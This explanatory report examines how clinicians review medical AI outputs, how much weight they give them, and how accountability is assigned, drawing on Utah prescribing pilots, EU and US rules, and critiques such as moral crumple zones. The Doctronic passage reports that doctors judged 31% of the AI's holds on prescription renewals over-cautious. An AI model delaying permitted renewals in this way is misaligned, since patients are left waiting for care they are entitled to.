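# Clinician Review of AI Outputs in Medicine: How the Weight Given to the AI Changes Decisions and Accountability

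## How AI outputs reach a clinician, and what weight and accountability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine detect abnormalities on scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease, propose treatments and draft prescriptions. Health insurers use similar software when deciding whether to pay for care. In most of these uses, the AI's output has no effect on the patient until a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed professional) reviews it and accepts, changes or rejects it. This arrangement is usually called a clinician in the loop. Price's *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* describes this clinician as mediating the algorithm by deciding whether and how to act on its output.

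Regulators rely on human review of AI outputs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published principles for medical software that cover how well the human and the AI perform as a team. However, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies and found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test either.

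Hospitals and regulators expect the clinician's review to catch the AI's errors and to ensure that a person is accountable for the decision. How well it can do either depends a good deal on when the clinician sees the output and how much has already happened by then.

### Five arrangements, by how much the AI's output settles

At one end, the clinician judges the case first and then sees the AI's output. Radiologists call an AI in this position a second reader. Strong and colleagues cite work on bleeding inside the skull in which AI support performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists. The output decides little here, because the clinician has already formed a view. Recording that view makes it possible to see later what the AI changed.

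More often, the clinician sees the AI output from the start. In a mobile lung-screening programme that Strong and colleagues describe, clinicians read the scans of a large rural population with software that detects nodules, then completed structured reports. The clinician still decides every case, but makes no separate first judgment to compare with the final one, and the software may have drawn the clinician's attention to some parts of the image and away from others.

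In triage, the AI sorts or prioritises cases before anyone has assessed them. Some hospitals use software that looks for strokes caused by a blocked major artery, so that staff can transfer those patients sooner to a hospital able to treat them. Researchers have evaluated such tools by "door-in-door-out" time, the time a patient spends at the first hospital before transfer. The AI's ordering matters even though a clinician eventually sees every patient, because a patient wrongly placed low in the queue waits longer and later review cannot undo the delay.

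The AI can also go further and write a draft for the clinician to sign. In fieldwork by Strong and colleagues, hospital coding specialists, who translate medical records into billing and diagnosis codes, treated the software's suggestions as a "rough draft" to check and correct. Doctronic, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals in the US state of Utah, is a more consequential case. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the patient proves their identity and names the drug, and the AI checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends renewal or holds the request. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription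 refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

Finally, an AI's output can take effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case, with people auditing afterwards. This is what autonomous AI means here. Another Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, is moving towards it in stages. Nolla's app scores a patient's acne from photographs, weighs the score against their medical history and picks one of eight creams or gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions of the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month.

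The Nolla plan shows that the arrangement depends on the workflow rather than the software, since the same app moves from draft-and-sign to audit-afterwards and the model need not change. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) describes the same kind of shift with widely used labels: a human is "in the loop" when they approve an action before it happens, "on the loop" when they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the AI decides and acts without review.

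### The decision buffer and its two jobs

A decision buffer is any step between an AI output and its effect on the patient that can stop an error, absorb blame, or both. In medicine, the main buffer is the clinician's review. The reviewing clinician usually does both jobs, but they can be separated. The Utah pilots include an example of a buffer that can stop errors without absorbing blame, and an example of one that can absorb blame without stopping errors.

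A buffer can stop errors without making anyone accountable for them. Legion, a third company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has built what the state calls hard stops into its system. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI halts the renewal and passes the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy. This software rule may prevent a dangerous renewal, but if it fails to trigger, no clinician was involved at that point who could explain why.

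In the reverse case, a person is accountable for an error but had no chance to stop it. According to HealthDay, Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's client alert, adds that the record shows the overseeing prescriber's national identification number so that pharmacies and regulators can find the prescriber. Once review happens after the fact, that prescriber may not see a case until the patient already has the cream, or may never see it. Later audits can still expose a faulty system and protect future patients.

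The ordinary case is between these two. A clinician reviews each output before it takes effect, and the clinician's name is on the result. Whether the review stops anything depends on what the clinician does with the output, so we need a way to measure that.

### Weight of advice

Suppose a radiologist looks at a head scan and puts the chance of a brain bleed at 20%. The AI's estimate, which the radiologist sees next, is 80%. The radiologist looks again and settles on 50%. Psychologists measure the AI's influence by the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

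weight of advice = (final − first) / (AI − first) = (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5

A radiologist who stayed at 20% would have given the AI a weight of 0, one who settled on 35% a weight of 0.25, and one who adopted 80% a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the first judgment and the AI's estimate are the same, because there is no distance to move. The weight in this case is 0.5 whether or not the patient is bleeding. Where the radiologist should have settled depends on how accurate each of the two estimates tends to be.

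People generally give their own first view more weight than someone else's advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, most of them doing everyday estimation tasks. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise.

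Clinicians using medical software fall in or slightly above that range. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an average weight of 0.44 to a prognostic algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician. The standard deviation for the algorithm was 0.36, which is very wide on this scale, so the average is a poor guide to any single clinician. Asking clinicians how much they rely on a system is also unreliable. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians deciding on admissions to intensive care moved 34% of the way towards the computer's advice while giving it a median trust score of 4 out of 10.

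Most clinical decisions are a yes or a no, and giving the AI moderate weight can be enough to change the answer. If the radiologist calls a neurosurgeon whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 30%, raising the estimate from 20% to 50% leads to a call, but it would not if the threshold were 60%.

### Switching and override rates

Many AI systems choose between two options instead of giving a percentage. For example, they flag a scan or leave it unflagged, or they approve a renewal or hold it. Weight of advice measures movement along a scale, so researchers count decisions for these systems instead.

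The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer. The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that the clinician's final decision goes against. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans, records an answer for each before seeing the AI's, and disagrees with the AI on 20. The radiologist then switches to the AI's answer on 12 and keeps the original answer on 8. The switching rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the override rate is 8 out of 200, or 4%.

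The 4% override rate does not establish near-total deference, because a radiologist who ignored the AI would have had an override rate of only 10%, given that the two agreed on 180 scans to begin with. Without the radiologist's first answers, nobody can tell whether agreement reflects shared judgment or the AI's influence. In interviews reported in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians working through treatment decisions with AI information most often agreed with it because it matched a plan they already had. Less often, they had no plan and adopted the AI's. Others agreed but denied that it had influenced them.

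In Doctronic's early results, Origo reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI held the remaining cases for more information, and the doctors thought 31% of those holds were over-cautious. Overall, the doctors disagreed with roughly 15% of the AI's outputs. The direction of the disagreement matters because excessive caution, which accounted for more than half of it, causes delay and inconvenience, while review before dispensing could matter to safety for the 9% of proposed renewals that a doctor would not have approved as they stood. The sample is small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

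An override rate also does not measure whether the overrides were correct. Overriding a correct output is under-reliance, while automation bias is following a wrong output that the clinician would have rejected on their own. Researchers can detect automation bias only in experiments or audits where they know the correct answer.

### The weight a clinician gives and the weight a workflow assigns

All these measures describe what clinicians do. Policies and workflows also assign a weight to the AI's output, usually without a number. The weight is low if the output is labeled "for decision support only" and high if the rule is that a renewal goes out unless somebody objects.

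The weight assigned to an AI output can differ considerably from the weight a clinician actually gives it. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave British general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients and asked them to estimate the chance of bowel cancer, first unaided and then with the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in their practice software. Half of the doctors first read that the algorithm was a decision aid and was "not intended to determine" referral decisions. On average, the doctors weighed the algorithm and their own judgment equally, like the radiologist in the head scan example who settles on 50%. The algorithm influenced them only slightly less when its estimate was far from their own.

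The gap matters where regulators use agreement as a test of safety. To reduce human oversight, Nolla must show at least 95% concordance between the AI's prescriptions and the reviewing physician's decisions, with no missed hard stops. Legion must exceed 98% over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. If the physician sees the AI's answer before deciding, concordance reflects both how good the AI is and how much weight the physician gives it, so a physician who approved everything would produce a perfect score.

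### Four kinds of accountability

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question and judge them, and the actor may face consequences. A claim that a clinician is accountable therefore needs to specify to whom and for what. In medicine there are four main answers.

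| Kind | Who can demand an account | Who has to give one | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Patients, families, colleagues | Anyone whose choices contributed, including managers and developers | Blame, an apology, loss of trust |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional regulator | Licensed clinicians | A reprimand, limits on practice, loss of the licence |
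| Civil liability | The injured patient or the family, through a court | Clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers | Compensation |
| Institutional and regulatory accountability | Employers, product regulators, government agencies | Staff, hospitals, companies | Dismissal, fines, new conditions, withdrawal of a product or permit |

If the radiologist in the head scan example settles on 50% and sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to be bleeding, the family may blame the radiologist, or the hospital that left one person to read too many scans. A court hearing a negligence claim would ask whether the radiologist met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the circumstances. A claim against the software's manufacturer would more likely depend on whether the product was defective. The licensing board can discipline the radiologist but not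 the manufacturer, and the product regulator can act only against the manufacturer.

Utah's pilots show how a government can loosen one of these relationships and leave the others in place. According to Holland & Knight, the state promised Nolla and two other companies that it would not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against them and some affiliated clinicians, which removes part of professional discipline. The agreements don't protect against lawsuits or change the standard of care, and federal law still applies. The companies also answer to the state office that runs the programme, which decides whether they may move to lighter review.

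Professional regulators had little say in the first of the pilots. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in the first phase, and the pilot continued. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* attributes part of the difficulty to the division of oversight in the US, where states oversee medical professionals and the federal government oversees medical technology. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state oversight, but some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital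 Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, although an insurer that compensates a patient still can't explain why the renewal seemed safe.

Researchers in this field mostly hold the clinician responsible. Strong and colleagues found thirteen papers that took this position, even where the AI improved performance. Two papers pointed to a tension in this position, because the clinician keeps the responsibility while influence over the decision spreads to vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow.

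## The view that the clinician should decide and answer for the decision

The thirteen papers that hold the clinician responsible reflect a widespread view that medical AI should advise and a licensed clinician should decide and answer for the result. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in June 2026 describing AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public*, the leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose member boards license and discipline US doctors, have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI.

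People who hold this view think the same person should have the power to refuse the AI's output and be accountable for the decision. They do not have to believe that clinicians are more accurate than software, or that doctors should keep doing everything they do now. Four arguments support giving both the power and the accountability to the clinician.

### What the clinician knows about the patient

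A model works only from the data it receives. Software that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, receives the tracing and perhaps the patient's age and sex. The physician may also know that the pain started after a fall, that the patient has stopped taking a medicine, or that the patient looks much worse than an hour ago.

Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. One physician, discussing the automated reader already in use, said that a tracing can resemble one diagnosis but that a different one becomes more likely "when you as a human consider the bigger picture". Another wanted to connect any AI interpretation with other measurements before acting on it.

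A made-up case shows how much the extra information can matter. Software estimates from a tracing that a patient has a 20% chance of having a heart attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. The physician also has a positive blood test result that the software did not receive. Among patients with this kind of tracing, a positive result is nine times as common in those having a heart attack as in those who are not. The result therefore raises the odds to 9 to 4, a chance of about 69%. The software's estimate may have been reasonable given the tracing, but the physician would still be wrong to adopt it.

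But if the software had already used the blood test, its 20% would include the result, and the physician who multiplied the odds by nine would be counting the test twice. To improve on the output, the clinician has to know which data the software used.

The argument is strongest for a clinician who has examined the patient. It is much weaker for a radiologist with a long queue of scans and a one-line referral for each, or for a doctor who approves a prescription renewal using only the answers an AI collected. Developers can also narrow the clinician's advantage by giving a model more of the patient's record, though this may not remove it. One of the Stockholm physicians mentioned body language and tone of voice, which are rarely recorded.

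### What the patient wants from treatment

Even a model with all the relevant facts could not settle many treatment decisions, because patients want different things. Blood thinners, for example, prevent some strokes and cause some serious bleeds. Suppose a model estimates that, among 100 similar patients, a drug would prevent three strokes a year and cause two serious bleeds. Two patients could accept this estimate and choose differently. One who considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad has a reason to take the drug, while one who considers a bleed twice as bad would count the harm as four against a benefit of three and could reasonably decline.

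Software that recommends the drug to both patients therefore contains a judgment about how bad a bleed is, whether or not its developers intended one. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* lists the usual objections to deep-learning models, including that their reasoning is too complex for anyone to inspect a model and see which values its recommendations favor. Supporters of the clinician's authority conclude that someone has to ask the patient. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that an August 2026 framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society made physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that fit patients' goals and circumstances. The framework also states that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

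This is a good argument for talking with the patient, but it supports the clinician's authority only indirectly. Doctors who never ask patients what they want can impose their own preferences as easily as software can. The argument also applies far more to some outputs than to others. Whether a head scan shows a bleed does not depend on anyone's values, though the decision to operate may.

### Someone to question, with something to lose

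A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask the doctor for reasons and complain to a licensing board if the answers are poor. An AI system can generate an explanation too, but no board can discipline it. Lorena Gonzalez, president of California's federation of labour unions, said in a statement published by the nurses' union National Nurses United that AI tools are "not licensed" and do not have to take a Hippocratic Oath.

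One difficulty with this view is that the doctor may not know why the AI produced its output. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed staff at a single National Health Service (NHS) trust in England for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. One senior doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it.

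Mishra argues that accountable use of AI does not require an explanation of the model's inner workings. Some of the Stockholm physicians made a similar point by comparing AI with the blood test for troponin, a protein that signals damage to heart muscle. Doctors act on troponin results every day, though few could describe the test's chemistry in detail. They can still explain why they relied on a result by citing the test's accuracy for similar patients, the other evidence that supported it and the alternatives. A doctor could justify relying on an opaque model in the same way, provided that somebody has tested it on similar patients and told the doctor the results. But one Stockholm physician, who would accept an unexplained number for a routine blood marker, wanted firmer evidence than an AI's suggestion before diagnosing an irregular heartbeat.

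The last argument is that a clinician whose licence and reputation are at risk has a reason to check the output properly. One Stockholm physician proposed handling AI readings like laboratory results. Each would arrive in an inbox and would not count until a physician had compared it with the rest of the clinical information and signed it. The physician who signed would be responsible if the diagnosis was wrong. The same physician said that an AI suggestion "puts you on the spot", because you then have to decide whether the computer is right.

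This seems plausible, but neither interview study measured whether clinicians who feel responsible check more carefully. Fear of blame can also distort a decision. A doctor who expects more criticism for overriding the AI than for following it has a reason to agree with it, whatever the scan shows.

### What clinicians and the public think

Nouis and colleagues spoke to 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators. Of these 40 people, 28 said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes and 23 said that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both opinions. One doctor said, "I'm the one signing the treatment orders", then asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. Another, who used AI to read chest X-rays, expected patients to blame the doctor if the software recommended an invasive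 test that turned out to be unnecessary.

The Stockholm physicians agreed that AI should support doctors, not replace them, but they were not hostile to it. One said that doctors would have an ethical obligation to use AI on ECGs if it were conclusively shown to be better for patients. Several saw a practical problem with being responsible for everything, since an AI that finds more abnormalities gives physicians more findings to assess.

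Both studies are small. The English participants were volunteers at one trust, and some spoke in focus groups where junior staff may have hesitated to contradict senior colleagues. The Stockholm interviews took place in early 2024, and none of the 12 physicians had used the newer AI systems in practice, although all of them used an older automated reader. The interviews are good evidence that clinicians expect to be responsible for decisions, but weak evidence about how well they handle that responsibility once the software is in daily use.

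Patients also seem to want a human reviewer. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that in recent polling more adults were open to health uses of AI if a person conducted the final review, and large shares considered human involvement important in their own care. However, people may want the review because they assume it catches mistakes, and if it does not, their acceptance of AI is based on a misunderstanding.

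### What the EU AI Act requires of developers and hospitals

The AI Act defines the overseer's role in law by placing duties on two parties. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the developer, who must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details can vary with the product.

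The hospital's main duty comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires anyone who deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to click "reject" doesn't really have the authority to override the system. Hospitals must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend its use if it may endanger health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

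The two articles specify a good deal about what overseers must be able to do, but very little about what they must do with each patient. They set no minimum time for a review and do not require the clinician to form a judgment before seeing the AI's. The provision on automation bias is particularly modest, because someone can know about the bias and still follow a wrong output.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing explains that most AI devices count as high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess them. Amendments to the Act in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date in the final text. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product must comply from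 2 December 2027.

MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, wanted to avoid the high-risk regime by having developers meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone, but it did not succeed. The Omnibus does allow the European Commission to lift AI Act duties that duplicate those in other product laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. The duties that apply to hospitals in 2028 may therefore differ from those now in the law.

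### The US test for decision-support software

US law uses the clinician's ability to review an output in a different way, to decide whether software counts as a medical device in the first place. Under a test that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision-support software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
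2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review independently the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

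The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data they built it on and how it performed in validation. The software should also show the clinician which patient information it used and which was missing. That would help the physician in the heart attack example avoid counting the blood test twice. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device, because a clinician with no time to review the basis for an output is likely to rely on it.

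The revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers one recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

AI that reads head scans or ECGs fails the first condition, however well its output is explained, and stays under FDA regulation. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's record can pass. The reasoning is that a clinician who can check a recommendation is a safeguard, so the government needs to check the software less. But the test is whether the software makes the clinician's check possible, not whether the check happens. If a hospital gives its doctors twenty seconds for each recommendation, the software may still qualify for the exemption, even though the doctors have no time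 to read the explanation that the exemption depends on.

### California's law and the AMA's policies

US states passed many AI laws in 2026, and KFF lists human oversight in health care among their most common subjects. Eight states restricted insurers' reliance on AI to deny or reduce coverage, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed professional to provide therapy. California's Assembly Bill 1979, signed on 30 September 2026 and in effect from 1 January 2027, covers clinical care more broadly.

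The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it because they thought its definition of AI could cover tools already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). Its wording later became weaker. The April version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would have required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a decision-support system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

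A doctor who approves every output without reading it still has the ability to exercise independent judgment but hasn't used it. Some summaries miss this distinction. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to ensure that the provider *exercises* independent judgment, which is closer to the April draft than to the law. The law's narrower language led some opponents to drop their opposition. The California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 physicians, opposed earlier versions for restricting AI too broadly but ended up neutral, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*.

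A stricter part of the law bars health facilities and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that only a licensed person may legally perform, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A California clinic would probably break this rule if it copied the later stages of Nolla's Utah pilot, in which the AI sends out prescriptions before any physician reviews them.

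The licence is also central to the AMA's position. At its November 2026 meeting, the association took the position that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, under the heading "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In a press release, it drew "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. Delaware's House of Representatives had already voted for a similar rule covering doctors and nurses, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026) reported in January. The AMA's June policies also call for software to give recommendations whose evidence physicians can understand and evaluate.

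The AMA has not been entirely consistent about where a clinician's authority comes from. In October it published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence does. On that principle, a system that performs well enough could earn some authority, but better performance makes no difference if authority depends on a licence that AI can never hold. The two positions are compatible while AI works under supervision, but they will be harder to reconcile if systems begin to outperform their supervisors.

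### Time, information and competence to disagree

All four arguments assume that the clinician is in a position to disagree with the AI, but clinicians often lack the time. A physician who spent three minutes checking each of 200 ECGs would need ten hours. At one minute each, the work would fit into a morning but leave little time to look up the patient's history, which was the first reason for having a physician check the output.

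Even with enough time, a clinician may lack the information needed to check an AI's output. Some AI systems detect signs of disease in an ECG that no human reader can see, or estimate a patient's risk of developing a condition years later. A cardiologist cannot check such a result by looking at the tracing again. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that physicians may become formally responsible for information they can hardly verify, explain or act on.

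Another difficulty is that the clinicians with the most to gain from AI are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. The Stockholm physicians thought AI would be particularly valuable to less experienced colleagues. Allgårdh and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which primary care physicians misclassified cardiac events in nearly half of cases. Regular use of AI could make this worse if doctors get less practice reading ECGs themselves.

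Supporters of clinician review accept most of this but conclude that hospitals should provide any time, training or information reviewers lack, just as they would provide more nurses if surgeons were operating without enough of them. Article 26 already requires that reviewers have support as well as competence. Allgårdh and colleagues recommend giving the AI a clearly defined role, limiting the number of alerts and training doctors so that they keep their own ECG skills. An administrator at the English trust described logging every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, then investigating both the algorithm and the users when errors recurred.

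Clinicians also need to be free to use their judgment. The argument for another California bill, AB 2575, as reproduced by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), was that employers were forcing health workers to use AI tools and should not be able to make them set aside their own judgment. According to Holland & Knight, the bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for following or declining to follow a decision-support system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed AB 1979. He objected to its standard of proof and said the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. California clinicians therefore have a law that protects their ability to disagree with an AI, but not the specific protection from employer retaliation that AB 2575 would have added. The AMA has since called for laws to protect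 doctors from liability when they decline an AI's advice.

Supporting reviewers properly costs money. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that opponents of a California bill on AI in psychotherapy, which Newsom also vetoed, complained that it would make clinicians consistently review and sign off on even routine AI activity. A defender of review can answer that a hospital with no time to check its AI's outputs should use less AI. That position is coherent, but many hospitals buy these systems to save clinicians' time, and more thorough review reduces the time saved.

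## The view that clinician review shifts blame without adding safety

If hospitals buy AI to save the time that careful checking would take, requiring clinician review may add little more than a signature. Several critics think this is the usual result. In their view, the software's errors still reach patients, but the clinician who approved them takes the blame.

Some critics object that clinicians take the blame for failures they could not have prevented, and others that patients get less protection than the word "review" suggests.

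### Moral crumple zones

The idea comes from industries that automated before medicine did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology, by taking the blame when the system fails.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for one crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but adds that the designers had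 left them to guess the water level and that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, shows how certification can determine in advance who gets blamed. Under the rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. Clinicians could be blamed in a similar way if a medical device's instructions require them to confirm every result, because the device would still have operated within its instructions when a clinician confirmed a wrong one.

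Elish uses a case from medicine to show that not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known accidents involving massive overdoses. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer, and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it by the time the public heard about the accidents. A clinician who reviews an AI's reading of a scan is easier to blame because they could have looked at the scan themselves.

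Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly through press coverage and official reports, and did not examine legal liability. Her cases show that people can blame the wrong person, but we can't estimate how often they do from a handful of famous accidents.

### Oversight as a reason to adopt bad software

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, and finds two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. And because policymakers assume that they can, the policies make it easier to adopt algorithms that would otherwise face more scrutiny.

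Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed and that the investigation had been "horrible". Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders, not the officers, had chosen to use it.

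According to Green, this lets institutions promote an algorithm's strengths but play down its role when criticized. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. He thinks an agency that would not trust an algorithm without a human check should either improve it or stop using it.

That advice is harder to apply in medicine, where doctors routinely combine tests they would not act on individually. Green also mentions a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users overrode many of its errors, so his pessimism about reviewers has at least one exception.

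His point about incentives carries over better. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe "human in the loop" as a reassuring label, used much as companies use "green". They note that some rights in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. Both gave organisations a reason to claim a human reviewer without saying what the reviewer does.

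The US exemption for decision-support software creates a similar incentive. Price observes that the exemption relies on health professionals having the time, training and inclination to evaluate recommendations, when in practice they may just pick the top item on the list.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians could absorb legal liability for AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

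One example is software that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept or override the recommendation. They may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and seeing its recommendation may make them doubt their own assessment. Yet NHS guidance in England says that a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

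Lawton and colleagues also explain why an injured patient in England would probably sue over the doctor's conduct rather than the software. In a product liability claim, the patient has to identify and prove a defect, which could require very expensive expert evidence if the model is opaque. It is also doubtful whether software supplied without hardware counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A negligence claim over the doctor's decision needs less evidence. Under vicarious liability, the doctor's employer has to pay for the doctor's negligence, so the patient can be confident that any damages will be paid.

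The last point complicates the metaphor, because in an NHS hospital the compensation comes from public funds, not the doctor. But the court must first find the doctor at fault. The doctor may also face a complaint to the regulator and the distress that often follows a serious error, which Lawton and colleagues say can include depression and post-traumatic stress. They suspect that an AI's error would be particularly hard to recover from, since clinicians usually cope partly by learning what went wrong, and they may be unable to find out why the AI erred.

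### The argument in steps

These writers emphasise different things, but their arguments fit together:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an error only if they had the knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. Clinicians who review AI outputs often lack one or both.
3. Naming the clinician as the final decision-maker moves the blame to them anyway.
4. Developers and hospitals then have less reason to fix the system.

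If all four claims are true, requiring review is unfair to clinicians and may leave patients worse off than if nobody had promised them a reviewer. No study could settle the moral claim about fair blame, and the evidence for the three empirical claims is uneven.

Most people would accept the moral claim, although a lot depends on what counts as control. A doctor who had ten minutes and did not open the patient's record had control and failed to use it, while a doctor with twenty seconds per case had little. The claim is also about blame, not compensation. Vicarious liability already makes employers pay for their employees' errors, and few people find that unjust.

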